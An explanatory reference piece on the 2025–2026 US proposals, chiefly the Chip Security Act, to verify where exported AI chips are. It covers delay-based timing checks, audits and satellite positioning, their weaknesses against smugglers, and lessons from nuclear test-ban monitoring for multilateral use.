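# Design choices in the 2025 US proposals to verify the location of AI chips

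## What were the 2025 proposals, and what has become of them?

Location verification is any method that lets someone other than a chip's owner confirm where the chip is, or that it is not somewhere forbidden. In 2025 the White House, Commerce Department officials and members of Congress from both parties proposed different forms of it for the AI chips that American companies sell abroad. The main legislative proposal is the Chip Security Act. By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, with two other chip bills, to the annual defence bill, but they had not yet released the text.

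### Chips, licences and diversion

The chips are data-centre processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running a large AI model. Operators install them by the thousand in racks of servers. Nvidia, the American market leader, has sold successive generations of these chips, from the H100 and H200 to Blackwell and then Vera Rubin. The chips are small for what they cost and will run in any data centre with enough power and cooling, so where they end up depends heavily on paperwork and the honesty of buyers.

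The central document is the export licence, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Where the rules require a licence, the exporter applies before shipping and tells BIS who the buyer is and where the chips are going. The applicant has no presumption of approval, as the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, explains in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The controls also cover re-exports, from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, to a new user within the same country. US law therefore still applies to a chip after it has left the United States, but BIS may not know where the chip is, because the licence records its intended destination and provides no later information about its location.

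Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export licence does not allow. Chips are usually diverted through a third country. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the process to the news outlet Transformer for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the GPUs legally, someone relabels them and ships them on to China, and the shell company disappears. He said consignments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

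The best-known recent case is that of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts its history. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, a matter that depends largely on where certain chips were, before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. A listing is an administrative measure, not a finding of guilt.

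Criminal cases show why looking at the boxes may not settle it. In one of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an editorial, the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and affix labels. In another, which the Justice Department announced on 25 March 2026, two Americans and a Chinese national had allegedly plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. (That comes to more than $280,000 apiece, a price that fits whole servers better than single chips.)

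The most concrete figure for the overall scale of diversion comes from a 2025 *Financial Times* investigation, cited by Transformer, which estimated that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months after a brief stop in Southeast Asian ports. One newspaper's estimate for such a short period is a poor basis for an annual total. There is now little dispute that diversion happens. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December 2026, after nearly 12 hours of closed-door questioning by members of Congress, he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to an opinion article in The Business Times, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert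 them.

A location check addresses only part of China's access to American chips. A Chinese developer can rent computing power on chips that are where their licence requires them to be, such as in a data centre in Malaysia. Commerce issued an interim rule against that practice on 16 November 2026. A chip's presence in China also doesn't prove that it was diverted, so whoever checks its location has to compare the result with the licence. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, and by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues note that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments.

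### The three sources of proposals

Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the first bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1705* (2025), on 8 May 2025. It went to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House counterpart, H.R. 3447, on 15 May, and it went to the Committee on Foreign Affairs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists seven original cosponsors. Including Huizenga, the group had four Republicans and four Democrats. Among the cosponsors were John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the chairman and senior Democrat of the House select committee on China, and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. The Democratic co-lead, Bill Foster of Illinois, is a physicist who had designed chips.

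The official purpose of both May 2025 bills is to make the Secretary of Commerce issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". This is the bills' term for a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure that secures an exported chip. (Firmware is the low-level software that a device needs to run.) A location check is one such mechanism.

The bills were introduced as old export limits were falling away and chip shipments looked set to grow. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that the Trump administration had just rescinded a Biden-era rule governing the global flow of advanced AI chips and had no replacement ready, while the president was touring the Middle East and announcing deals to send chips there. The sponsors addressed this situation in the House bill's opening findings, which state that chip security mechanisms may allow "increased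 flexibility in export controls" and larger, quicker shipments to international partners. From the start, then, the sponsors were partly arguing for selling more chips to countries that would accept the checks.

The White House recommended in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 that the government explore using location verification features on advanced chips. Commerce Department officials also discussed such features that year. Their views are particularly important because their department would have to turn any of these proposals into a rule.

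### From two bills to the defence package

Supporters of the House bill started to rewrite it before any vote. The July 2025 draft, a marked-up substitute dated 15 July among the amendment papers of the U.S. House of Representatives, added examples to the bare definition of a chip security mechanism. The first was periodic on-site audits, which require nothing of the chip. The same month, two industry bodies, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, wrote to the Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements and to ask for a review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

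Huizenga next tried to use the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy and authorises spending for the military. Members try to attach other measures to the NDAA because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The August 2025 amendment, a House discussion draft dated 29 August and headed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, would have added the Chip Security Act to that year's bill, but the attempt failed. A related measure, the Gain AI Act, would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips. It got further, but Nvidia and the White House worked to have negotiators drop it from the final package.

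The Chip Security Act returned through the ordinary legislative process. On 26 March 2026, a day after the Justice Department announced the $170 million case, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0, as Ripon Advance reported in *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The substitute would require mechanisms a year after enactment, rather than the 180 days in the May 2025 bills. Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal training who compared the two versions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), also found that the Secretary's duty to require improved mechanisms later had become optional. Her assumption that industry pressure explains the longer deadlines is plausible given the July letter, but it is a guess.

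CBO published its cost estimate on 1 May 2026. It expected BIS to need 10 more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million over 2026–2031. It listed their tasks as finalising regulations, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports to Congress, but did not include running a network to check chips' locations. IAPS, in an estimate reported by Transformer, said this would take 100 to 500 new landmark servers (computers at known places that time a chip's reply to work out the farthest away it could be), at about $25,000 a year each. At that rate, 500 servers would cost $12.5 million a year, more than CBO allowed for the whole period. CBO's figure makes sense only if exporters or someone else would do most of the checking and send BIS the results. CBO also noted that private companies would have to supply information on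 request, but judged that this would cost them less than $214 million a year, the threshold at which the law counts such costs as significant.

The proposal returned to the defence bill in June 2026, when Huizenga offered an amendment to the following year's bill. The amendment, dated 28 June, keeps the one-year deadline (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). In the Senate, Roger Wicker had reported that chamber's own defence bill, S. 4784, from the Armed Services Committee on 15 June (U.S. Senate, *S. 4784*, 2026). A month later, according to a news report republished by Senator Banks's office, the Chip Security Act and two companion bills were to be included in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill assemble for the floor (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

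The two companion bills affect what a location check would enforce. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including equipment from Dutch and Japanese companies. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its 2027 defense authorization bill, but the Senate's version had only come out of committee, so the two chambers still had to reconcile them (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

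The politics changed in November, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that sits from January 2027 and a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive drew attention to how the administration had policed chip sales. Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both backed putting chip restrictions into the final defence bill. Jeffries pointed to the provisions already in the Senate's version, which by then contained all three bills, according to The Korea Times in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

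This account of the bills' current status relies on a report of 4 December 2026 by the journalist Maggie Eastland. House and Senate leaders had approved attaching the three bills to the final defence package, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, gave it on 3 December. Eastland's anonymous sources said that the bills had undergone "minimal changes" and that the package might come out within the week. Congress still had to pass it and the president to sign it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says he thinks Donald Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending it authorises. The fate of the Gain AI Act is a reason for some caution, but that bill died during negotiations,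 a stage the Chip Security Act has now passed.

Nvidia has moved some way towards the bill's aims. It and other companies in an industry group had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November, Eastland reports, Nvidia announced that "neocloud" customers (specialist firms that rent out AI computing) outside the United States would have to run Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia program that can show US government auditors where the chips are. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it is weaker evidence that tracking would work on smugglers, who have a strong incentive not to run the software properly.

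Until the package appears, the June 2026 amendment is the closest guide to its wording, but the two may differ. Lawmakers circulated revised versions in November, and Eastland's sources did not specify which text had changed so little. Even small edits can matter. Under the committee's March text, as Rehman quotes it, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden places. Under the June amendment, the rule "may include" that duty, so BIS might not be told of a failed check.

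### Why the wording matters to other governments

Multilateral use means that two or more governments, whether allies or rivals, rely on the same location checks. Each government would need a reason to believe the results even if it did not trust the others.

The Act's sponsors did not write it with an international agreement in mind, and Beijing, whose participation would matter most in any arrangement between rivals, has repeatedly denounced the three bills as attempts to weaponise trade and technology. But the American rules would shape equipment and practices well beyond American enforcement. Chip makers would choose mechanisms for products they sell around the world, and some company or agency would hold the secret keys that chips use to prove their identity. The Commerce Department might also build a record of where exported chips are. Rehman objects that the committee's text makes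 this record optional, partly because the record could help verify a future treaty.

Wording that works well for export control can leave out something a foreign government would insist on. The June 2026 amendment, for instance, does not direct the Secretary to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States. That limit makes sense for catching smugglers, but a rival that accepted the same system would open its own imported chips to checks without learning anything about chips in the United States.

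## How can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

The leading method, which researchers call delay-based verification, is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a landmark server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer means that the chip is near. According to Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (IAPS, 2024), much of this method comes from work on cloud storage, where customers wanted to know whether a provider had moved their data abroad to save money. A smuggling network, or a government that supports one, has more to gain from cheating than those providers did, and more money to spend on it.

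### The challenge and the reply

The chip also has to identify itself, because a fast answer from another machine doesn't show where the chip is. Each chip has its own device key, a secret number with a public counterpart, and uses it to sign a message. The public key is enough to check the signature but not to produce one.

There must also be a way to know whose public key it is. The manufacturer therefore issues a certificate, a short statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip, and signs it with its own secret key, the manufacturer root key. Manufacturers often put intermediate keys between the root and the chip, but the principle is the same. The device key identifies the individual chip, and the signature made with the root key is the reason to believe the chip is real and not software imitating one.

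A check then runs as follows:

1. The landmark server picks a random number that it has never used before, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives.
4. The server uses the manufacturer's public root key to check the chip's certificate, and the public key in the certificate to check the signature.
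5. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance. The verifier, the party that runs the check, decides whether that distance is short enough for the chip to pass.

The random number has to be fresh, because otherwise someone could record an old reply and play it back from somewhere else. The server's clock times the exchange, so the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock. The exchange also gives the verifier no access to the data on the chip, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

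A GPU usually can't carry out this exchange alone. According to an outline with no named author or date, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an ordinary processor in the same server handles the network traffic and should do no more than relay messages that the GPU has signed. The outline also recommends timing many exchanges in a row, typically 20, and using only the fastest. Congestion can slow a reply but can't speed it up, so the fastest one gives the most information about distance.

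### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply arrives t milliseconds after the challenge left, the signal has had, on average, at most t/2 milliseconds for each leg of the journey. The distance d, in kilometres, therefore has an upper limit:

d ≤ 200 × t/2 = 100t

Radio and laser links can outrun fibre, but nothing can outrun light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. That gives the strict limit:

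d ≤ 300 × t/2 = 150t

The time the chip spends signing counts towards t. A slow chip therefore makes the limit looser, but not wrong.

Suppose a chip is licensed for use in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore receives its reply after 12 ms. The chip is within 1,200 km of the server if the signal travelled through fibre, or within 1,800 km at the strict limit, the speed of light in a vacuum. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, well within both distances. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, outside both. A reply from there would take at least 26 ms through fibre, or 17 ms in a vacuum. The margin is thinner for Hainan, the large Chinese island nearest to Singapore, which is just under 2,000 km away. The strict limit rules it out at 12 ms but not at 14 ms.

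The reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur. The chip could be in Jakarta, about 900 km from Singapore, or in Singapore itself. That may not matter for export control. Brass and Aarne distinguish between finding a chip that could be anywhere and showing that a chip is outside a restricted country. The second task is much easier because it needs only one server close enough to the chip and a cut-off time for the reply. A reply after the cut-off doesn't rule out the restricted country, which is a reason to investigate.

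A chip in Shenzhen could pass as one in Kuala Lumpur only if its reply arrived sooner than physics allows. Delaying the reply or sending it by a longer route increases t and widens the circle, so the chip looks farther away. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper that GeoComply, a seller of location checks, wrote with an advocacy group, therefore calls it "physically impossible" to make a chip appear closer than it is.

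That is true of the strict limit, but many systems don't use it. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so the strict limit usually gives a much larger circle than necessary. Designers can shrink the circle by estimating distances from the typical delays that landmark servers measure between one another. A chip with an unusually fast connection could then look nearer than it is, though never nearer than 150t allows.

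Brass and Aarne illustrate the effect of this choice with real ping times between data centres, in an example where the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 ms to reach it one way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. From Shanghai the signal takes 24.24 ms, so the circle grows to 4,848 km and the chip correctly fails. But if the verifier uses the strict limit, the circle for the Tokyo chip grows to 1,400 km and includes part of north-eastern China, so that chip fails too. After some experiments with ping times, Brass and Aarne thought that this might happen in more than half of cases. The obvious remedy is a closer server, which costs money.

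Using more servers also narrows the area, because each reply time gives a circle around a different server and the chip has to be inside all of them. If a second server, in Bangkok, received a reply from the Kuala Lumpur chip after 14 ms, the chip would also have to be within 1,400 km of Bangkok, which would rule out Jakarta, about 2,300 km away. The servers can also time one another to detect one that is in the wrong place or that someone has tampered with.

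Some locations remain difficult to verify no matter how many servers there are. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a server in Gdańsk would need a reply within about 1 ms to rule Kaliningrad out. Cable routes can also make response times a poor guide to distance. Brass and Aarne found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

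### The H100 prototype, accuracy and cost

Transformer mentions a successful demonstration of the method with Nvidia's H100, using servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the H100 prototype as "rudimentary". The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, cites working H100 prototypes as evidence that the technology is ready. Neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald give the builder's name, the number of chips or the error in kilometres. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check and that rented servers can be used as landmarks, but it doesn't show how accurately the system locates a chip or how well it resists cheating.

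The identity half of the check is better documented. Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* explains how to perform remote attestation on H100s, in which the chips prove their identity and condition to a distant party. Intel (2026) offers its own service for attesting H100 and B200 chips. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), Nvidia has also built location software, initially for its Blackwell chips, which have more attestation features than the H100's generation.

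The best accuracy figures come from tests on other internet-connected machines. Brass and Aarne give a range of about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and where the servers are placed. Recent algorithms have brought the median error below 10 km with many well-placed landmarks. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz, who located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and Peiyao Sheng and colleagues, who reached similar precision in the United States with 450.

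An error of 100 km is small enough for most export-control purposes. But that accuracy may be harder to achieve in Southeast Asia, the usual route for diverted chips, than in Europe and the United States, which have dense networks. Where infrastructure is less developed, internet providers sometimes send domestic traffic through another country, which distorts the timing.

Avellar and Grunewald give no figure in kilometres. They rate the method's effectiveness as "high", by which they mean that even a well-resourced, state-linked buyer would find it difficult to evade. They say the ratings are their own judgement and aren't based on tests. The rating seems generous for that kind of buyer, since they also describe ways to manipulate the result, and Brass and Aarne expect that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could get round such a system. The rating is more plausible for the brokers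 and shell companies that do much of the smuggling.

The cost estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Brass and Aarne estimate that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They assume several dozen servers at most, each costing a very tentative $1,500–3,000 to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald allow up to $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. They credit both figures to Brass and Aarne, but the second matches the later IAPS estimate that Transformer reported. That estimate assumes several times as many servers and a much higher cost per server.

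Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the trade that the checks would police. It is about 7 per cent of the value of a single $170 million consignment that prosecutors described in March 2026. These estimates leave out the work for chip owners, who would have to open their firewalls to the landmark servers and deal with any false alarms.

### Audits, declarations and satellites

The bills allow several methods, including delay-based checks and older alternatives. The table draws on Avellar and Grunewald's comparison and on Brass and Aarne's account of satellite positioning.

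| Method | What a pass shows | How often | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | The device key is within a certain distance of a server | Near-continuous, once the chip is running and online | From under $1 million over several years to $12.5 million a year plus firmware |
| On-site audit | Equipment with the right serial numbers was in the building that day | Occasional, mostly at high-risk sites | High for each visit, with no published total |
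| Random return request | The owner could deliver a particular chip at short notice | On demand, for a small sample | Shipping, secure storage and trained staff |
| Owner's declaration | The owner has made a formal statement about the chip | At each sale, or in periodic reports | Low |
| Satellite positioning | The receiver has reported a position | Continuous where there is a signal | A receiver and antenna, probably outside the building |

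An on-site audit gives the most specific answer. Inspectors can visit the room, check a random sample of serial numbers against the records and see whether the equipment works. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits as highly effective but labour-intensive, and say they are best kept for risky exports. They don't estimate what audits cost. As a rough guide to scale, their lowest estimate for a landmark network, $2.5 million a year, would pay for about ten BIS employees at the Congressional Budget Office's average of $240,000 each.

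People can also deceive an auditor, for instance with dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, one of whom allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection of dummy servers. Even when an inspection is honest, the chips can be moved afterwards. GeoComply cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used chips that had passed inspection in data centres in other countries and were then dismantled and shipped to China.

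An inspector can strengthen an audit by having a powered-on chip sign a challenge while they are in the room. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming with this kind of cryptographic test. The test needs no landmark servers, because the inspector already knows where the chip is.

With random return requests, BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which would be hard if the chip were in another country. Avellar and Grunewald think data centres could handle these requests, because they already swap out faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, operators physically replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. Video inspections are cheaper than visits but give weaker evidence, since a dishonest operator could replace the live feed with a synthetic one.

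A declaration by the owner is the cheapest evidence and the weakest, because someone willing to smuggle chips is presumably willing to sign a false form. It is mainly useful as a record that investigators can compare with shipping documents and with what they later find. Foreign data centres with Data Center Validated End User status, a BIS authorisation for approved operators, already provide such records, because they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

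A delay-based check can provide some evidence for these statements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents location verification partly as a cheap way for honest owners to show that they still have their chips. On this view, the owner makes a claim that someone else can test, which is less intrusive than tracking, and customers may accept it more readily.

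Satellite positioning is far more precise than any of these methods, accurate to about 3 metres in good conditions. But the receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust both the receiver and the signals reaching it. Ordinary GPS signals are easy to fake. In 2013 researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used fake signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments detecting the change. The signals also often fail to penetrate the walls of a data centre, so the owner would probably need an outside antenna, and the system would then locate the antenna rather than the chip.

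Authenticated signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo satellites, would partly solve this problem. The unsigned paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends them as a supplement at sites near a restricted border, where timing-based checks work worst.

No single method covers everything, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining methods in layers. Delay-based checks would run all the time, video inspections would periodically confirm the results, and inspectors would visit high-risk sites or follow up on anomalies.

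### Stolen keys, relayed replies and silent chips

The timing test locates a device key, so if someone copied the key out of a chip, another machine could answer from a permitted place while the chip worked somewhere else. GeoComply describes the key as "unextractable", which is too strong. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself, very small and difficult to remove. The outlet adds that a motivated actor with highly specialised tools might still try. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that Nvidia's security features aren't designed to resist advanced attackers with physical access to the chip, which a smuggler would have.

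Because every chip has its own key, a thief would have to repeat the work for each chip, which is a serious obstacle to diverting thousands. But anyone who obtained the manufacturer's root key could issue convincing certificates to any number of fake chips, and verifiers would have to stop relying on that key until the manufacturer replaced it.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves in them, without using a key. The verifier would record each chip's responses to a set of challenges before sale and compare later responses with that record. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, Tee and Happel identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from one run and every time from two runs.

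The result is promising, but it comes from a very small sample, and the method does not yet combine well with using timing to measure distance. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of only 1 per cent (29 ms) could add an error of 2,900 km to the distance estimate. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the running time has to be consistent and that a cheat must not be able to shorten it. They have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, move or change temperature.

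A relayed reply reaches the server through another machine. If the chip itself signs the message that the server is timing, relaying does little harm, because the signal still has to travel to the chip and back and the detour can only add time. Relaying is more dangerous when the system identifies one device and times another, such as the ordinary processor that handles the network traffic. The timing then shows where that processor is, and the verifier has to assume that the GPU is beside it. This assumption is safer for newer products that package the two together.

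A chip in a crate or a warehouse can't answer a challenge, so the method can't detect diversion in transit until the chip is due to come online. An owner can also disconnect a working chip. A missing reply could mean a power cut, a new firewall, a resale or a smuggled chip, and timing can't distinguish between them. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* would therefore require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning. The rules would also have to set how long a chip may go without replying before it fails the check, and what happens to its owner then.

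## What would a second government need before it could rely on such checks?

When an American agency checks a chip, it relies on the chip maker's root key, the clock in a landmark server and the software that signs the reply. It has some reason to trust all three, because an American company designed the chip and has to answer to American law. A second government that hears only that the chip passed doesn't have that reason. Before it could rely on the result, it would need five things:

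1. Independent checking: it can confirm the result without taking the word of the first government or the chip maker.
2. Reciprocity: the same checks cover chips on every party's territory.
3. Inspectability: each party can confirm that the mechanism does only what its makers have declared.
4. Limited disclosure: a check reveals the agreed fact about a chip and little else.
5. Change only by agreement: no party can alter the mechanism or its rules alone.

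These five conditions are this reference's own synthesis. They draw on arms control, where governments have long had to rely on instruments in places a rival controls, and on recent research into AI agreements.

### The instrument on the host's territory

The problem of the keys is older than AI chips and also arises in monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. Under such a ban, one state (the monitor) would receive readings from instruments on the territory of another (the host). The monitor might fear that the host would forge readings to hide a test, and the host might fear that the instruments would send out secrets along with the readings.

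Gustavus Simmons, who worked at the US nuclear weapons lab Sandia, explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) why ordinary encryption can't both let the host read messages and prevent it from forging them. If a single key both locks and unlocks messages, the host needs that key to read them but could also use it to write convincing forgeries. The monitor could hand over each key after its message had been sent, but by then the host would be too late to stop any hidden information from getting out.

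Public-key cryptography solves this with two keys. The instrument holds a secret key that produces messages, and the host gets a different key that only reads them. The host opens each message, checks that it contains only the agreed reading, and sends it on. The monitor then looks for an expected pattern in the message, which a forger without the secret key could produce only by luck. In Simmons's example, the reading is 48 bits long and the pattern is 16 zeros at the end, so a made-up message has one chance in 2^16, or 65,536, of passing. Modern digital signatures use the same principle, but forgeries are far less likely to pass. A later Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended public-key methods for monitoring systems shared by many states.

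A location check has the same parts. The chip is the instrument, the device key signs its reply, and the owner can read the reply but can't forge it. But here the verifier times the reply, so each millisecond the host spends reading it adds 100 km to the chip's maximum distance from the verifier. The host would have to filter replies automatically in a fraction of a millisecond, or keep copies and read them afterwards.

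Using signatures leaves open the question of who should supply the keys. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, proposed a chain of authentication channels, one contributed by each party. Each party then has to trust only the part it contributed. An undetectable forgery would require all of them to act together, and an outside arbiter could also be convinced that the data are real. For a chip, this might mean one signature under the maker's key and a second under a key supplied by the other government. But the scheme assumes that the instrument is trustworthy and that only its data can be tampered with, which is a lot to assume about a chip designed by a company from one of the parties' countries.

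Simmons had also found a way to cheat that the host can't detect, which he called a subliminal channel. Suppose the instrument secretly holds two signing keys, and the host's reading key opens messages from either. The host sees the correct reading every time, but the monitor learns one extra bit from which key the instrument used.

Some signature schemes leave room for much more. In one by Taher Elgamal, the signer picks a random number r, computes x = w^r (mod p) from public numbers w and p, and solves this equation for y:

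m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

Here m is the message, u is the secret key, and x and y make up the signature. If the signer replaces r with a hidden message, the signature still passes verification, and anyone who knows u can rearrange the equation to recover the hidden message.

A chip maker that kept copies of its device keys would know u for every chip. If the chips used a scheme of this kind with 256-bit random numbers, a common size, the 20 signatures in one location check could carry 640 bytes. That is far too little to steal an AI model, but enough to report how busy the chip has been. Simmons's result shows only that an owner who read every reply couldn't rule this out, not that any chip does it.

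### What each condition guards against

A second government that runs its own landmark server can measure the timing itself. Establishing the chip's identity is harder, because the certificate still comes from the chip maker. A maker working with its government could certify software imitations that would keep answering from the agreed site after the real chips had left. If the maker also runs the servers, the second government has no independent evidence. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia's location software works this way, and they warn that anyone who controls a landmark server can falsify its measurements directly.

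*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, argues for reciprocity because governments may be unwilling to restrain their own AI development if they can't tell whether others are doing the same. Export controls don't require reciprocity, and some export checks would look odd in reverse. If China were an equal party, for example, a random return request could oblige a data centre in Virginia to deliver a chip to the Chinese embassy in Washington within a day or two.

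The subliminal channel is one reason for inspectability. Another is that unpublished firmware could hide many simpler tricks. Publishing the firmware would help, but the second government would also have to know that the chip in the rack matches the published design. Baker and colleagues list how to compare a scanned chip with its design files as an open research problem. O'Gara and colleagues raise the related concern that the design must not leak chip owners' intellectual property or give anyone unauthorised access to their data.

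Limited disclosure matters because a full register of chips, with owners and addresses, shows where a country's data centres are. Baker and colleagues note that the known locations of AI computing clusters could guide enforcement. A rival government could also use those locations to plan sabotage or a military strike. A check with one landmark server reveals much less, for instance only that a chip is within 1,200 km of Singapore.

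This condition conflicts with independent checking. If every government runs its own servers, each chip falls within more circles, which narrows down its position. An agreement could limit the number of servers and where they stand, or let the host see data before the other side does. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe a device called the Red Box that gives the host this first look when nuclear warheads are monitored. It confirms that the data came from authentic monitoring equipment, signs them and sends them to the host for review. The host then forwards them to the monitor.

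Without the fifth condition, a government could accept a harmless mechanism that later became harmful. A remote update might add a function that switches chips off, or the maker might stop recognising the certificates of one country's chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, must approve and install every upgrade and software patch for equipment that it shares with the operators of nuclear sites (Tolk and Zendel, 2009, *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*). The equipment stays under seal, and the operator can't access it unless the agency is present.

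The IAEA's rule protects the inspector, but rivals would need one that protected both sides. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, though this would slow urgent security fixes.

### How nuclear monitors share data and equipment

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but its preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, already runs the treaty's monitoring network. The network will have 337 facilities when complete, and the United States, Russia and China all host stations.

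In the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the host state owns and operates each station under the authority of a common secretariat, which must give all parties equal access to all the data, raw and processed. Some technical changes to the network, such as moving a station, need the agreement of the states directly affected. During an on-site inspection, the inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to the inspection's purpose, but it may not use this right to conceal a violation.

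Planners of the CTBT monitoring system saw early on that digital signatures would not be enough. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* pointed out that governments also needed a system they could trust for creating and distributing keys. Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* recommended authenticating the commands sent to stations as well as the data they send back, and protecting the sensors against tampering.

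Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how such a system works in practice. They don't name the organisation, but its range of sensors and the project's start in 1999 closely match the test-ban network. Its member states would not let the organisation vouch for the data on their behalf, so no step that mattered could depend on one person:

1. A team at the monitoring site creates the station's key pair and satisfies itself that nobody has interfered.
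2. Members of the team sign the public key and send it to a central office.
3. At the office, a minimum number of authorised people, m out of a total of n, have to check those signatures and approve the request.
4. The office issues a certificate for the key, and the data centres use it to check everything that the station sends.

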